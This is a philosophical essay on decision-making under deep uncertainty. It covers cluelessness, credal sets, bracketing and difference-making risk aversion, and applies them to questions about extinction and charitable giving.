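Buchak's rule changes how an agent uses its probabilities, but the agent still needs a probability for every outcome. Someone asking whether the future will be good may not have one. If the evidence fits a 40% chance of a good future about as well as a 70% chance, the expected value of survival could be negative or positive, and no attitude to risk can determine which it is.

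### Two kinds of cluelessness

Every action has consequences that nobody can foresee. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, they delay others, and some of them conceive a child that day. Because a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, helping her changes who is born, and therefore everything those people and their descendants do.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), rejects two reasons for dismissing such effects. The first is J. J. C. Smart's view that remote consequences soon fade to nothing, like ripples on a pond, when in fact the number of people whose identity the act affects grows with each generation. The second is that the good and bad effects will cancel out. But if each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total's expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, and is about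 80 after 10,000 effects. The effect on the old lady is almost certainly a tiny part of the difference your act makes.

A maximiser of expected value can still ignore the rest. For any story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If you give both stories the same probability, they cancel out when you compare the expected values of the two acts. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it does no harm.

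The philosopher James Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book with a plain cover from a shelf. The probability that it is red is one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one quarter if you divide them into red, blue, yellow and green. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be true, because the statistics of medical trials depend on such assumptions. She adds that the stories about the old lady match so exactly that equal probabilities are clearly right.

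Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when an agent has real reasons to expect better long-term effects from one option, different reasons to expect them from another, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Researchers can estimate how many children the nets save, but saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assign each side a probability of one half just because neither is conclusive.

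Whether the future's value is positive or negative is a problem of this complex kind. Optimists argue from what future people will want, and pessimists from by-products such as factory farming. These arguments concern different mechanisms and do not match each other the way the stories about the old lady do. This is another reason to doubt the step from complete ignorance to equal probabilities in *Axiological Cluelessness*.

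### Sets of probabilities

When no single probability assignment is justified, philosophers often represent an agent's beliefs by a set of assignments, called a credal set. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for doing so: any single number would be arbitrary, and the evidence is often compatible with many. On their account, one option is at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high on every assignment in the set. If an option has the higher expected value on some assignments and the lower on others, neither option is better, and the two are not equally good either.

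Here each assignment of probabilities gives a well-defined expected value, but different assignments give different values. In Wilkinson's problem, by contrast, the expected value does not exist.

A credal set still involves arbitrary choices. An agent that cannot justify choosing 55% may find it just as hard to justify a range of 40% to 70% rather than 38% to 73%. The range still better describes someone who has no view on whether the probability is 45% or 60%, but the choice of endpoints matters when a decision rule depends on them.

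### One case under rival rules

In the earlier case, the future is worth +100 or −100 if humanity survives, and extinction is worth 0. If the agent's probability *p* of the good future lies between 40% and 70%, the expected value of survival ranges from −20 to +40.

Maximality is the most permissive of the usual rules. It forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every probability assignment and better on at least one. Survival is better than extinction if the probability is 70% and worse if it is 40%, so maximality permits either. A rule that forbids an option whenever an alternative is better on any assignment would forbid both, so the agent would do wrong whatever it chose.

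Greaves thinks neither rule explains why cluelessness feels so uncomfortable. Maximality permits both options, which puts the clueless agent in the position of a donkey between two equal bales of hay. The donkey should just pick one, and few people would worry about the choice. Greaves finds a third rule more promising, under which an option is neither definitely permitted nor definitely forbidden if it is best on some probability assignments but not on others. This fits the discomfort better, although it gives no more help with the choice.

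Other rules reduce the range to a single number. An agent can judge each option by its worst expectation, which for survival is −20. The Hurwicz rule, which takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages the worst and best expectations. If *h* is the weight on the worst:

Score of survival = *h* × (−20) + (1 − *h*) × 40 = 40 − 60*h*

Survival beats extinction if *h* is less than two thirds. Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. Survival falls short by 20 if the right probability is 40%, and extinction falls short by 40 if it is 70%, so this rule favours survival.

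| Rule | Figures compared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | −20 to +40 against 0 | Permits either |
| Worst expectation | −20 against 0 | Extinction |
| Hurwicz, with half the weight on the worst | +10 against 0 | Survival |
| Hurwicz, with three quarters on the worst | −5 against 0 | Extinction |
| Minimax regret | Shortfall of 20 against 40 | Survival |

Judging by the worst expectation leads to an extreme result here, even though it sounds cautious. If the agent's range for *p* ran from 49% to 99%, the expected value of survival would run from −2 to +98, and the rule would rank extinction first. It would do so for any range that dips below 50%, however high the other end. The rule also counts against small increases in the chance of survival. In the earlier example, humanity's chance of survival was 80% if the agent did nothing and 81% if it tried. The worst expectations are −16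 and −16.2, so the agent should not try, and anything that made survival less likely would score higher still. A fairly optimistic agent therefore gets the same advice that seemed unacceptable when it came from a pessimist's expected value.

The Hurwicz rule avoids this for moderate weights, but its result depends on two numbers that are hard to justify, *h* and the endpoint of the range. If the lowest probability falls from 40% to 30%, the worst expectation becomes −40, and the rule favours survival only if *h* is below one half. Maximality gives the same answer in both cases, because it depends only on whether the range includes probabilities on both sides of 50%.

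### Permitting too much and missing sure gains

The drawback of this stability is that maximality permits a great deal. If R. N. Smart's ruler has a range of 40% to 70%, maximality allows the ruler to use the weapon. But it does rule out some options. Suppose the agent can raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, which changes expected value by between −0.2 and +0.4, give people alive today a benefit certain to be worth 0.1, or do nothing. Maximality forbids doing nothing, because the certain benefit is better on every probability assignment, but it permits either of the other two options.

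Kollin and colleagues think a maximiser has no grounds for a stricter rule. If neither option is better, forbidding one would mean that what the agent may do no longer depends only on what is best. They also deny that unwelcome advice shows that credal sets misdescribe our beliefs. That is a fair defence of credal sets, but it leaves a ruler without the objection to using the weapon that most people will think the ruler needs.

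A second objection is that an agent following either rule can pass up a sure gain over a series of choices. Suppose one project is worth +5 if the future is good and −4 if it is bad, and another is worth −4 if the future is good and +5 if it is bad. Doing both is worth +1 whatever happens. If the probability of a good future, *p*, is between 40% and 70%, the expected value of the first project ranges from −0.4 to +2.3 and that of the second from −1.3 to +1.4. An agent following maximality may refuse each project when it is offered, and one following the worst-expectation rule must refuse each project considered alone. Either agent can end up with 0 instead of 1.

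An agent that uses the worst-expectation rule can avoid refusing both projects by looking ahead. Once it had accepted the first, it would accept the second too, because that would turn a worst expectation of −0.4 into a certain +1. It therefore knows that accepting the first project leads to +1 and refusing it leads to 0, so it accepts.

Looking ahead does not help an agent that uses maximality. Even after accepting the first project, it may refuse the second, because the first alone could be worth as much as 2.3. Kollin and colleagues therefore adopt what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice. The agent considers whole plans, keeps only those it would never have a reason to abandon, and then rejects any whose result is worse than that of another remaining plan. On every assignment, refusing both projects is worse than accepting both, so a wise agent never plans to refuse both.

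Wise choice also blocks a money pump against agents that cannot rank their options. Suppose such an agent has a sure benefit of 1 and can swap it for the survival of humanity, worth between −20 and +40. It can then swap that for a sure benefit of 0.9. Maximality permits each swap, although together they lose 0.1 for certain. A wise agent may keep the 1 or stop after the first swap, but it cannot plan to make both swaps. The drawback is that its permitted choices depend on its past. After the first swap it must refuse the 0.9, although an agent that had never held the 1 could take it. Kollin and colleagues accept this because the agent never has to choose an option that it ranks below another.

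### Setting the unclear effects aside

Wise choice prevents a clueless agent from losing for certain, but does not help it choose between helping people today and trying to improve the far future. Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means basing the decision on the effects one can assess and setting aside those one is clueless about. Their example comes from Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Either gift could also affect whether the world runs out of resources.

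| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | 10 | 0 | −100 | +50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | +50 |

If the donor supports Make-A-Wish, the probability of running out is 30%, and the gift's expected value is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If the donor supports Against Malaria, the population may grow, and the probability of running out could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The expected value then ranges from −60 to 15. Since 6 lies inside this range, maximality permits either gift. If the donor ignores the future, Against Malaria is worth 10 and Make-A-Wish is worth 1, so Against Malaria is the better gift, as most people would think.

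However, the published numbers contain a slip. The value for future people is 5 if the donor grants the wish and between −70 and 5 if the donor buys nets. The wish is therefore at least as good for them on every probability assignment and better on most, so the donor is not clueless about them, and neither version of bracketing ranks the gifts. The example works if the lower end of the range is 20% instead of 30%. The value for future people if the donor buys nets is then between −70 and 20, which can be better or worse than 5, so the donor can set future people aside. The fix is easy, but it shows that the method can depend on exactly where a range ends.

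An agent who uses bracketing sets aside an effect when they cannot tell which option it favours, whether the effect is near-term or far-off. Future people therefore do not count for less because they live later. The agent also does not set aside effects for being improbable, since an effect they set aside, such as running out of resources, could be quite likely.

### Bottom-up and top-down bracketing

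Kollin and colleagues develop two versions of bracketing. In bottom-up bracketing, the agent sets aside each person for whom it cannot tell which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. In top-down bracketing, the agent looks for groups of people for whom the total effect is clearly better under one option or equal under both, and which it cannot enlarge without losing that clear verdict. If there are several such groups, one option ranks above another only if it is better for at least one group and worse for none.

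In the repaired charity case, both versions set aside only the future people and recommend Against Malaria. They differ in the next example, where an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias, so the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%.

| Option and result | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, tails | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
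| B, heads | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, tails | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

B has a higher total however the coin lands, so it statewise dominates A. But the agent cannot say which option is better for the second or third person. The second does better under A if heads is likely and under B if tails is likely, and the reverse is true for the third. Using the bottom-up method, the agent sets both of them aside and chooses A because of the first person's single unit. Using the top-down method, the agent finds that B is clearly better for all three people taken together, so has no reason to set anyone aside and chooses B.

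A simple fix would be to follow the total whenever it clearly favours one option, and bracket from the bottom up otherwise. Kollin and colleagues reject this because the problem returns if we add a fourth person whose prospects are so unclear that the total no longer clearly favours either option. The method would then choose A again, even though B is clearly better for the second and third people together.

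Someone who thinks that morality is about justifying a choice to each person separately might defend the bottom-up result. If the agent explained its evidence to all three people, the first could say that one option was better for them, but the second and third could not. However, the agent also knows that B will give either the second or the third person 20 units, while A will give those two 10 units in total, and the bottom-up method does not use that knowledge.

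The top-down method also has an odd implication. If a fourth person has the same prospects as the first, the method favours A when applied to only the first and second people, and A again when applied to only the third and fourth. But when applied to all four, it favours B, with a total of 20 against 12. Kollin and colleagues reply that the second and third people give a strong reason for B only when the agent considers them together. They are right, and this oddity seems much easier to accept than violating dominance.

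### Rankings that go in a circle

Both versions can also produce cycles. Here is an example with two people, in which the agent again knows nothing about the coin's bias.

| Option | First person | Second person, heads | Second person, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When the agent compares A with B, it cannot tell which is better for the second person, so it considers only the first and prefers A. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But if it chooses C over A, the second person gains at least 8 units and the first loses only 2, so it prefers C to A. The ranking is circular because the comparisons don't all set aside the same people.

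Many philosophers think that "better than" cannot work this way. Kollin and colleagues answer that bracketing can be a theory of which option to choose rather than of which is better. For an agent who faces all three options at once, they suggest a rule that permits all three but still forbids a slightly worse copy of A.

The cycle also exposes the agent to the scheme that cost the dean's candidate a fee. The agent holds A and can either pay a small fee to keep it or refuse and be offered B and then C. Like the candidate, it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing.

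Kollin and colleagues avoid this by making total value the first test. They rule out any plan that is clearly worse for everyone taken together than another plan the agent could carry out. Keeping A to the end fails this test because C has the higher total whichever way the coin lands. Paying the fee fails for the same reason. That leaves the plans that end in B and C, and bracketing favours B. No money pump can work, because the first test removes every plan that leads to a sure loss.

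The agent then takes B, although it ranks A minus the fee above B when it compares the two directly. Kollin and colleagues think this is acceptable because total value should take priority whenever it clearly favours one option, and they prefer the top-down method for the same reason. They are less confident that they have found the best rule for a series of choices, especially when the agent could gather information that would change which effects it sets aside. Their rule may not recommend gathering that information, though a plausible rule often should.

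### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, argues in a series of essays that cluelessness is far more common than most altruists think. The main reason he gives is unawareness, since an agent cannot assign sensible probabilities to possibilities it has never thought of. Tremlett summarised the argument when he announced the EA Forum's Cluelessness Critiques Competition in June 2026. In plain terms, the argument is as follows.

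1. An impartial altruist is justified in preferring one action to another only if the first has a higher expected value, in a broad sense that does not require exact figures.
2. We should not represent how good actions are with precise expected values.
3. Nor should we force ourselves to make a best guess when our understanding of the consequences is too coarse.
4. When we build explicit models of all an action's consequences, our understanding is too coarse to compare actions.
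5. The same is true when we reason informally.
6. So impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other.

A little unawareness can make the sign of the future's expected value unclear. Suppose an agent thinks that, among the futures it has considered, the chance of a good one is between 55% and 70%. The expected value of survival is then between +10 and +40. Now suppose the agent assigns 20% probability to futures it has never thought of, and has no idea how many of those are good. The overall chance of a good future could be anywhere from 0.8 × 55% = 44% to 0.8 × 70% + 20% = 76%, so the expected value ranges from −12 to +52. In this example, the sign is unclear whenever the unconsidered futures have a total probability above about 9%.

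Kollin and colleagues add that there is no principled way to decide how much probability to reserve for what we have not considered. They also doubt that we can avoid the problem by focusing on events that would fix the course of the future, such as extinction. Even if we knew the value of such an event, we might not know whether our efforts would make it more or less likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

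Greaves and MacAskill have defended longtermism against this kind of worry by saying that no reasonable credal set would include an assignment on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues quote the passage and call this confidence unjustified. The disagreement is partly about evidence. Examples of backfiring cannot settle it, because they show that harm is possible but not that a reasonable agent must take seriously an assignment on which harm is as likely as benefit.

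### Replies from the 2026 competition

The competition attracted 76 essays, according to *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (2026). Magnus Vinding shared second place with "Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification". The judges saw some promise in the winners' approaches, but did not award the additional prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional essay, and their minds "have not been significantly changed". This is weak evidence that the replies fail, because the judges were DiGiovanni himself, Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, and Mogensen, who wrote *Maximal Cluelessness*.

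In the comments on the announcement, Arepo accepted that a precise probability can feel arbitrary but denied that this is a reason to avoid it, since no other method seems less arbitrary. DiGiovanni replied that the method is unjustified precisely because it involves choosing one number from many for no reason, and that having nothing better to use is a poor defence. This is a strong objection to precise probabilities. But an agent that uses a credal set also has to set a boundary somewhere, and in the charity case the difference between 20% and 30% determined whether bracketing gave an answer.

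Arepo also suggested assigning an expected value of zero to everything we know nothing about. In the example of the unconsidered futures, this means treating half of them as good. The chance of a good future is then between 54% and 66%, and survival has a positive expected value across that range. DiGiovanni objected that when we discover a new consequence, we should change our beliefs about those we have not yet discovered, which breaks the symmetry. Arepo answered that we can update when that happens and keep the value at zero until then.

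Greaves's distinction helps to decide between them. Zero is reasonable for possibilities that have exact opposites, like the stories about the old lady. But an agent usually knows something about what it has missed, because it can look back at considerations that people noticed late, such as the suffering of wild animals. The agent may still be clueless about whether that history gives more reason to expect good surprises or bad ones. Arepo's zero is therefore not justified as a general rule.

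Arepo's best point is that expected value has a good record in short-term decisions, and that no sharp line separates these from long-term ones. But this record gives only limited support for using expected value in long-term decisions. A forecaster can check how often it rains on days given a 70% chance of rain, while nobody can check a forecast of whether the next million years will be good. The lack of a sharp line is also a problem for DiGiovanni, because ordinary decisions have large and unclear long-term effects too, so his conclusion applies to all of them.

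A commenter in the *Cluelessness critiques week discussion thread* found such pervasive cluelessness counter-intuitive. Greaves noticed the same difficulty in 2016. People choose careers, decide whether to have children and vote on taxes with real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet we would think something had gone wrong if they were always paralysed. She concludes that either the worry about charity is excessive too, or she has misidentified its source.

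This is a good reason to doubt that conflicting arguments always leave an agent clueless, but it does not show that the agent's best guess about the far future is worth much. Someone choosing a degree can at least draw on the experience of people who made similar choices.

DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns only impartial altruism, so an agent may still have other reasons to act, such as promises or loyalty. But Tremlett reported one judge's warning to anyone who hopes to abandon impartial reasoning altogether: any plausible moral view should imply that, other things being equal, we ought to save two drowning children rather than one. The view then needs to explain why this is still true when we don't know the long-term effects of each rescue. Bracketing offers an explanation, since we can tell what a rescue does for the children.

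### Bracketing an uncertain future

Bracketing changes the verdict on survival if we include the people alive today. Suppose the rest of their lives is worth +1 in total, and everything after them is still worth between −20 and +40. Survival is then worth between −19 and +41, so its sign is still undetermined. If the agent treats all later lives as one group, it sets that group aside and compares +1 for survival with 0 for extinction. The ruler then must not use the weapon, because it would take good lives from the people who exist now.

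The agent also has a reason to prevent extinction, although a much smaller one than longtermists usually claim. If extinction would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Kollin and colleagues say that bed nets save a life for a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 per life, saving 8,000 lives would cost $40 million, so an agent that counts only present lives should prefer work against extinction if it achieves the same reduction in risk for less. Kollin and colleagues are right that bracketing tends to favour decisions based on near-term effects, but those effects do not always favour bed nets. The agent still needs good reason to believe that the work makes extinction less likely.

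This result depends on treating the future as a single group. Suppose the agent divides it into the happy people who would exist in the good future and the miserable people who would exist in the bad one, and counts never existing as 0. Survival gives the happy people between +40 and +70 and the miserable people between −60 and −30. Survival is then clearly better for the present and happy people taken together, and extinction is clearly better for the present and miserable people taken together. Adding the remaining people to either group removes the clear verdict, so top-down bracketing gives no answer. The bottom-up method gives none either, because it can assess every group separately and must then add them all up, which leaves the sign undetermined again.

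Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead of persons. If an agent can't tell whether survival makes a particular region in the far future better or worse, it can set that region aside, whoever might live there. This restores the verdict in favour of survival, but regions don't have interests. An agent that cares about people needs some reason beyond getting a clearer answer to organise its decisions around places.

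Top-down bracketing also doesn't protect against choosing extinction when the sign is clearly negative. If *p* lies between 20% and 49%, survival is worth between −59 and −1, including the people alive today. Its value is negative for every probability in the range, so the agent sets nothing aside and ranks extinction first. If the top of the range rises to 51%, survival is worth between −59 and +3, and later lives alone are worth between −60 and +2. Both ranges now include positive and negative values, so the agent sets the future aside and ranks survival first. A maximiser with a single probability also switches at some point, but it is indifferent between the options there. Under bracketing, raising the top of the range by two percentage points turns a firm recommendation of extinction into a firm recommendation of survival, which is hard to accept in such an important decision.

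An agent can know that some changes would improve the future without knowing whether its expected value is positive or negative. Suppose the agent in the original example can give people in a bad future an extra 10% chance of averting it, leaving a value of 0, without affecting good futures or the chance of survival. If humanity is certain to survive, this adds 6 units when *p* is 40% and 3 when it is 70%. The gain is positive on every probability assignment, so the agent should prefer this work to doing nothing under maximality, the worst-expectation rule, the Hurwicz rule and top-down bracketing. DiGiovanni challenges the assumption that anyone knows which work has this effect. If the project might instead lower the chance of averting a bad future by 5 percentage points, its value ranges from −3 to +6, and the agent is clueless about the project too.

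## Avoiding harm of one's own making

Some agents who fear that a project will backfire care less about how bad the world might become than about making it worse themselves. Philosophers call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. A decision rule can represent it by comparing each option with doing nothing and giving extra weight to any harm the option would add. The attitude usually includes an aversion to the risk of changing nothing.

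### Scoring the difference an option makes

For each possible state of the world, the agent takes the value that would result from acting and subtracts the value that would result from doing nothing. Positive differences are gains and negative ones are harms. If *k* is the weight on harms:

Score of acting = expected gains − *k* × expected harms

When *k* is 1, the score is the ordinary expected difference, and the agent chooses as a maximiser would. When *k* is above 1, harms count for more than gains of the same size. Doing nothing always scores 0, because it is the baseline for comparison.

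If *k* is 2, the earlier attempt with a 30% chance of adding 100 and a 40% chance of removing 100 scores 30 − 80 = −50, compared with an expected value of −10. Extra weight on harm can only lower a score, so the rule forbids every attempt that a maximiser would reject in favour of doing nothing, and may forbid others.

That list includes some drastic actions. Take the earlier case where survival was worth −10, with a 45% chance of +100 and a 55% chance of −100. A maximiser in the position of R. N. Smart's ruler would use the weapon. Compared with doing nothing, the weapon has a 55% chance of preventing a loss of 100 and a 45% chance of destroying a gain of 100. With *k* at 2, the destroyed gain counts double, so the weapon scores 55 − 90 = −35 and the ruler refuses. An agent averse to bad outcomes as such, who follows Buchak's rule, would be even more inclined than a maximiser to use the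 weapon, because it removes the worst outcome. If the chance of a good future fell below one third, the weapon would score above 0 and the ruler would use it.

Most discussion of the attitude concerns charity. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Evie, who can spend $1,000 on reducing the risk of human extinction or on global health. She accepts that the work against extinction has the higher expected value, but the chance that her money makes the difference may be one in a trillion trillion. Many people with similar choices prefer global health and say that the alternative is too risky, meaning that their own money might achieve nothing. Evie's choice barely changes humanity's risk of extinction, and a person who feared extinction itself might be keener than a maximiser to reduce that risk.

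*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how much of this aversion is needed to change such choices. In its models, a small amount makes the more speculative projects against existential risk score worse than doing nothing, and a moderate amount does the same to the safer ones. A risk-neutral person would accept a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people instead of saving 10 for certain. Someone who would insist on at least a 3% chance should not fund any of the existential-risk projects in the models. These results assume that a project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If lowering the probability also counts, projects that will probably help and are unlikely to backfire can still do well.

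### The conflict with benevolence

Greaves and her co-authors argue that difference-making risk aversion is incompatible with pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when the first is better. *Philosophical Studies* published a peer-reviewed version of their paper in 2024.

They begin with a cruder wish to make a difference. Jacinta and Abdullah both see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. Her mistake is to count everything she directly causes as her own achievement. If she compared the result with what would have happened otherwise, she would see that jumping in makes things worse.

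The scoring rule already makes that comparison, but it still conflicts with benevolence when the agent is uncertain. The following case, adapted from one of theirs, has two equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the agent does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Value if the agent acts | 0 | 11 |
| Difference made by acting | −10 | +11 |

Acting is stochastically dominant over doing nothing, because both options give a 50% chance of reaching at least 10, but only acting gives any chance of 11. But if *k* is 2, acting scores 5.5 − 10 = −4.5, so the agent declines to act. The same happens for any *k* above 1.1.

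As with the lottery tickets earlier, a benevolent agent should not care which of two equally likely states brings which result. The agent who declines is therefore responding to which state its own contribution falls in, rather than to how good the world is.

In the original example, no option causes harm. Doing nothing again yields 10 or 0, option A yields 20 or 10, and option B yields 10 or slightly more than 20. B stochastically dominates A. But A always makes a difference of 10, while B makes a difference of either 0 or slightly more than 20, so an agent who dislikes that spread prefers A. An agent who gives extra weight only to harms would choose B, and would choose wrongly only in cases like the one in the table.

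Greaves and colleagues do not claim that these preferences are immoral, since people may have moral aims besides benevolence. They suspect that many donors really want their own lives to be more meaningful. That motive is understandable, but the preferences conflict with benevolence, which is awkward for someone who expects to find meaning in being benevolent. The argument applies fully to an agent whose stated aim is to make the future as good as possible.

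Doing nothing gives a 45% chance of +100 and a 55% chance of −100, and using the weapon rules out both outcomes. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, so a benevolent ruler may refuse to use the weapon, though not for the reason that the scoring rule gives.

### When two careful agents do worse together

The paper's second argument concerns groups. Rio and Renzo each choose between two interventions. Safe saves two lives for certain but also does harm equivalent to the loss of half a life. Risky has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. If both choose Risky, one of them will save four lives and the other none. The table gives the total lives saved, minus the harm.

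| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

Suppose each of them values a difference at the square root of its size, so that saving four lives counts only twice as much as saving one. Safe is then worth √1.5, or about 1.22, and Risky is worth half of √4, which is 1. Each chooses Safe whatever the other does, and together they achieve 3. If both had chosen Risky, they would have achieved 4 for certain.

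Agents who give extra weight only to harm can make the same mistake. Each of the two projects described earlier was worth +5 in the circumstances where the other was worth −4, so doing both guaranteed +1. Suppose two people each decide on one project, and both think the good and bad outcomes are equally likely. With *k* at 2, each project scores 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so both people refuse and lose the guaranteed gain.

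Benevolent people can also get bad results together. For example, two friends may fail to meet for lunch because each is mistaken about where the other will go. Greaves and colleagues therefore define a narrower problem, strong collective defeat, in which people agree on the probabilities of the possible states, yet every stable combination of their choices is statewise dominated by some other combination. A combination is stable if nobody would prefer to change their own choice while the others' choices stay the same.

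1. Truly benevolent preferences cannot lead to strong collective defeat.
2. Difference-making risk aversion can lead to it.
3. So difference-making risk aversion is not truly benevolent.

Premise 1 holds for risk-neutral people who have the same values and probabilities. They all rank the combinations in the same order, so nobody would want to depart from the one with the highest expected value, and no other combination dominates it.

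The premise is less secure for people who are cautious about outcomes. In another of the paper's examples, Hong and Liu both care only about the total number of lives saved, but Hong is risk-averse and Liu is risk-neutral. Each has an option that is better by their own standard whatever the other does, but if both take it, the result is certain to be worse than if neither had. Greaves and colleagues reply that perhaps one of the two is not truly benevolent, or that the definition should exclude differences in caution just as it excludes differences in belief. This is reasonable, since Rio and Renzo have the same attitude and still do badly. But the argument then depends on a judgement about what to blame for a bad result, and they admit that it is not watertight. The argument from stochastic dominance does not depend on such a judgement and is more convincing.

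Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make together. But limiting the group to the two of them seems arbitrary. If it includes everyone, caring about the difference the group makes becomes very similar to caring about the world.

An aversion to unknown probabilities can cause the same trouble. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 in unknown proportions. Bussaba bets on black and Rochana on red, and each chooses an urn. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn, or the equivalent of 10.5 with the unknown one. If each thinks her chance of winning with the unknown urn could be as low as 40%, her expected saving with it could be as low as 4.2 lives, compared with 5 with the known urn. Both therefore choose the known urn and save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, one of them would certainly have won, and they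 would have saved the equivalent of 10.5.

### Why making the difference might matter

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, who helped build one of Rethink Priorities' models, suggests that a defender of the attitude could argue that it is a useful strategy for agents who ultimately care about the world as a whole. A donor can make an educated guess about how much good a gift will do, but has no idea how much value the world will contain afterwards. Similarly, parents who look after their own children may do more good overall than parents who try to look after everyone's, because they know what their own children need.

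This strategy is weak because it discards information about how things would go otherwise. Someone who must pay a bookmaker $1,000 tomorrow should play safe if they have $950, but should try a long shot if they have only $100. How cautious to be depends on the starting position, which the scoring rule ignores. Clatterbuck suggests using the rule only where it does not lead to choosing a stochastically dominated option, and doubts that it is often the most effective strategy even then.

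She also considers whether making a difference could have moral value in itself. In one example, a philanthropist called Jane thinks there is only a 1% chance that farmed insects can feel anything, but she still moves millions of dollars from helping malnourished children to improving conditions on insect farms. An onlooker might protest that Jane is almost certainly wasting the money. This protest is not self-centred, because what Jane does makes the onlooker's own life no more or less meaningful. But the onlooker may be protesting because hungry children seem to have a stronger claim to help, rather than out of an aversion to futility.

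We also seem to care about who actually causes what. If two people drive home drunk and one kills a child, many people judge that driver more harshly, though both took the same risk. This is good evidence that actual results affect how we assign blame. But it is little help in deciding how to choose beforehand, because the two drivers had equally strong reasons not to drive.

Finally, Clatterbuck suggests that improvement may be valuable. A life that goes from misery to joy seems better than one with the same total happiness that goes from joy to misery, and perhaps the same is true of the world. However, improvement over time differs from improvement compared with doing nothing. A person who prevents a decline makes a large difference even though the world gets no better than it was, and the world can improve while that person does nothing. So this intuition supports caring about whether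 the world improves over time rather than about one's own contribution to it.

### Paralysis and some repairs

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to difference-making risk aversion but argues that the standard version could favour doing nothing in almost every situation, because nearly every action has unpredictable side effects.

Suppose that helping the old lady across the road has a one in a million chance of leading to a disaster worth −100 million units, and an equal chance of preventing one. For a maximiser, these possibilities cancel out. With *k* at 2, they add 100 − 200 = −100 to the score. If the help itself is worth 1 unit, helping scores −99, so the agent doesn't help. This agent therefore can't use Greaves's solution to simple cluelessness, because equal chances of good and harm no longer cancel out.

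The rule also discourages people from changing course. Suppose a charity is already running a project that is equally likely to add 100 units or remove 100. If *k* is 2, starting such a project would score −50. Persuading the charity to stop would also score −50, because stopping might prevent the gain. An agent following the rule would therefore neither start the project nor try to stop it.

One of several repairs St Jules proposes is to give less than proportional weight to both large gains and large harms, so that equal chances of each cancel out again and the agent can help the old lady. But this version still violates stochastic dominance in the example with options A and B, since a certain gain of 10 counts for more than an even chance of slightly over 20. The ruler also no longer refuses the weapon, because it is more likely to prevent a loss of 100 than to destroy a gain of 100, and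 the two now have equal weight.

Another repair is to sort each option's results from worst to best before comparing them. In the case with two equally likely states, the sorted results are 0 and 10 for doing nothing and 0 and 11 for acting. The differences are 0 and +1, so the agent acts. Sorting guarantees that the agent never prefers doing nothing to an option that stochastically dominates it. The ruler still refuses to use the weapon, which scores −35 as before. The drawback, as St Jules points out, is that the sorted differences are no longer the differences the agent would actually make. Someone who adopted the rule because they cared about their own effect on the world may see little reason to use this version.

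### Whether doing nothing is neutral

All the versions so far compare options with doing nothing, but it is not always clear what counts as doing nothing. In a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves suggests that for a donor it could mean leaving the money in the bank or spending it on very expensive coffee. St Jules mentions a donor whose recurring payments continue unless they are cancelled. If the baseline is whatever happens when the donor takes no further action, giving counts as doing nothing for this donor but as taking a risk for someone who has to make the same gift by hand.

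The choice of baseline matters most when the stakes are highest. Suppose the future has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, so survival has an expected value of +20. With *k* at 2, harms count double, so using the weapon to destroy humanity scores 40 − 120 = −80, and the ruler rightly leaves it alone. Now suppose an asteroid will end all sentient life unless the ruler deflects it. The baseline of doing nothing is now extinction, so deflecting the asteroid scores 60 − 80 = −20, and the ruler lets it hit. With this weighting, the ruler makes the same two choices whenever the chance of a good future is between one third and two thirds.

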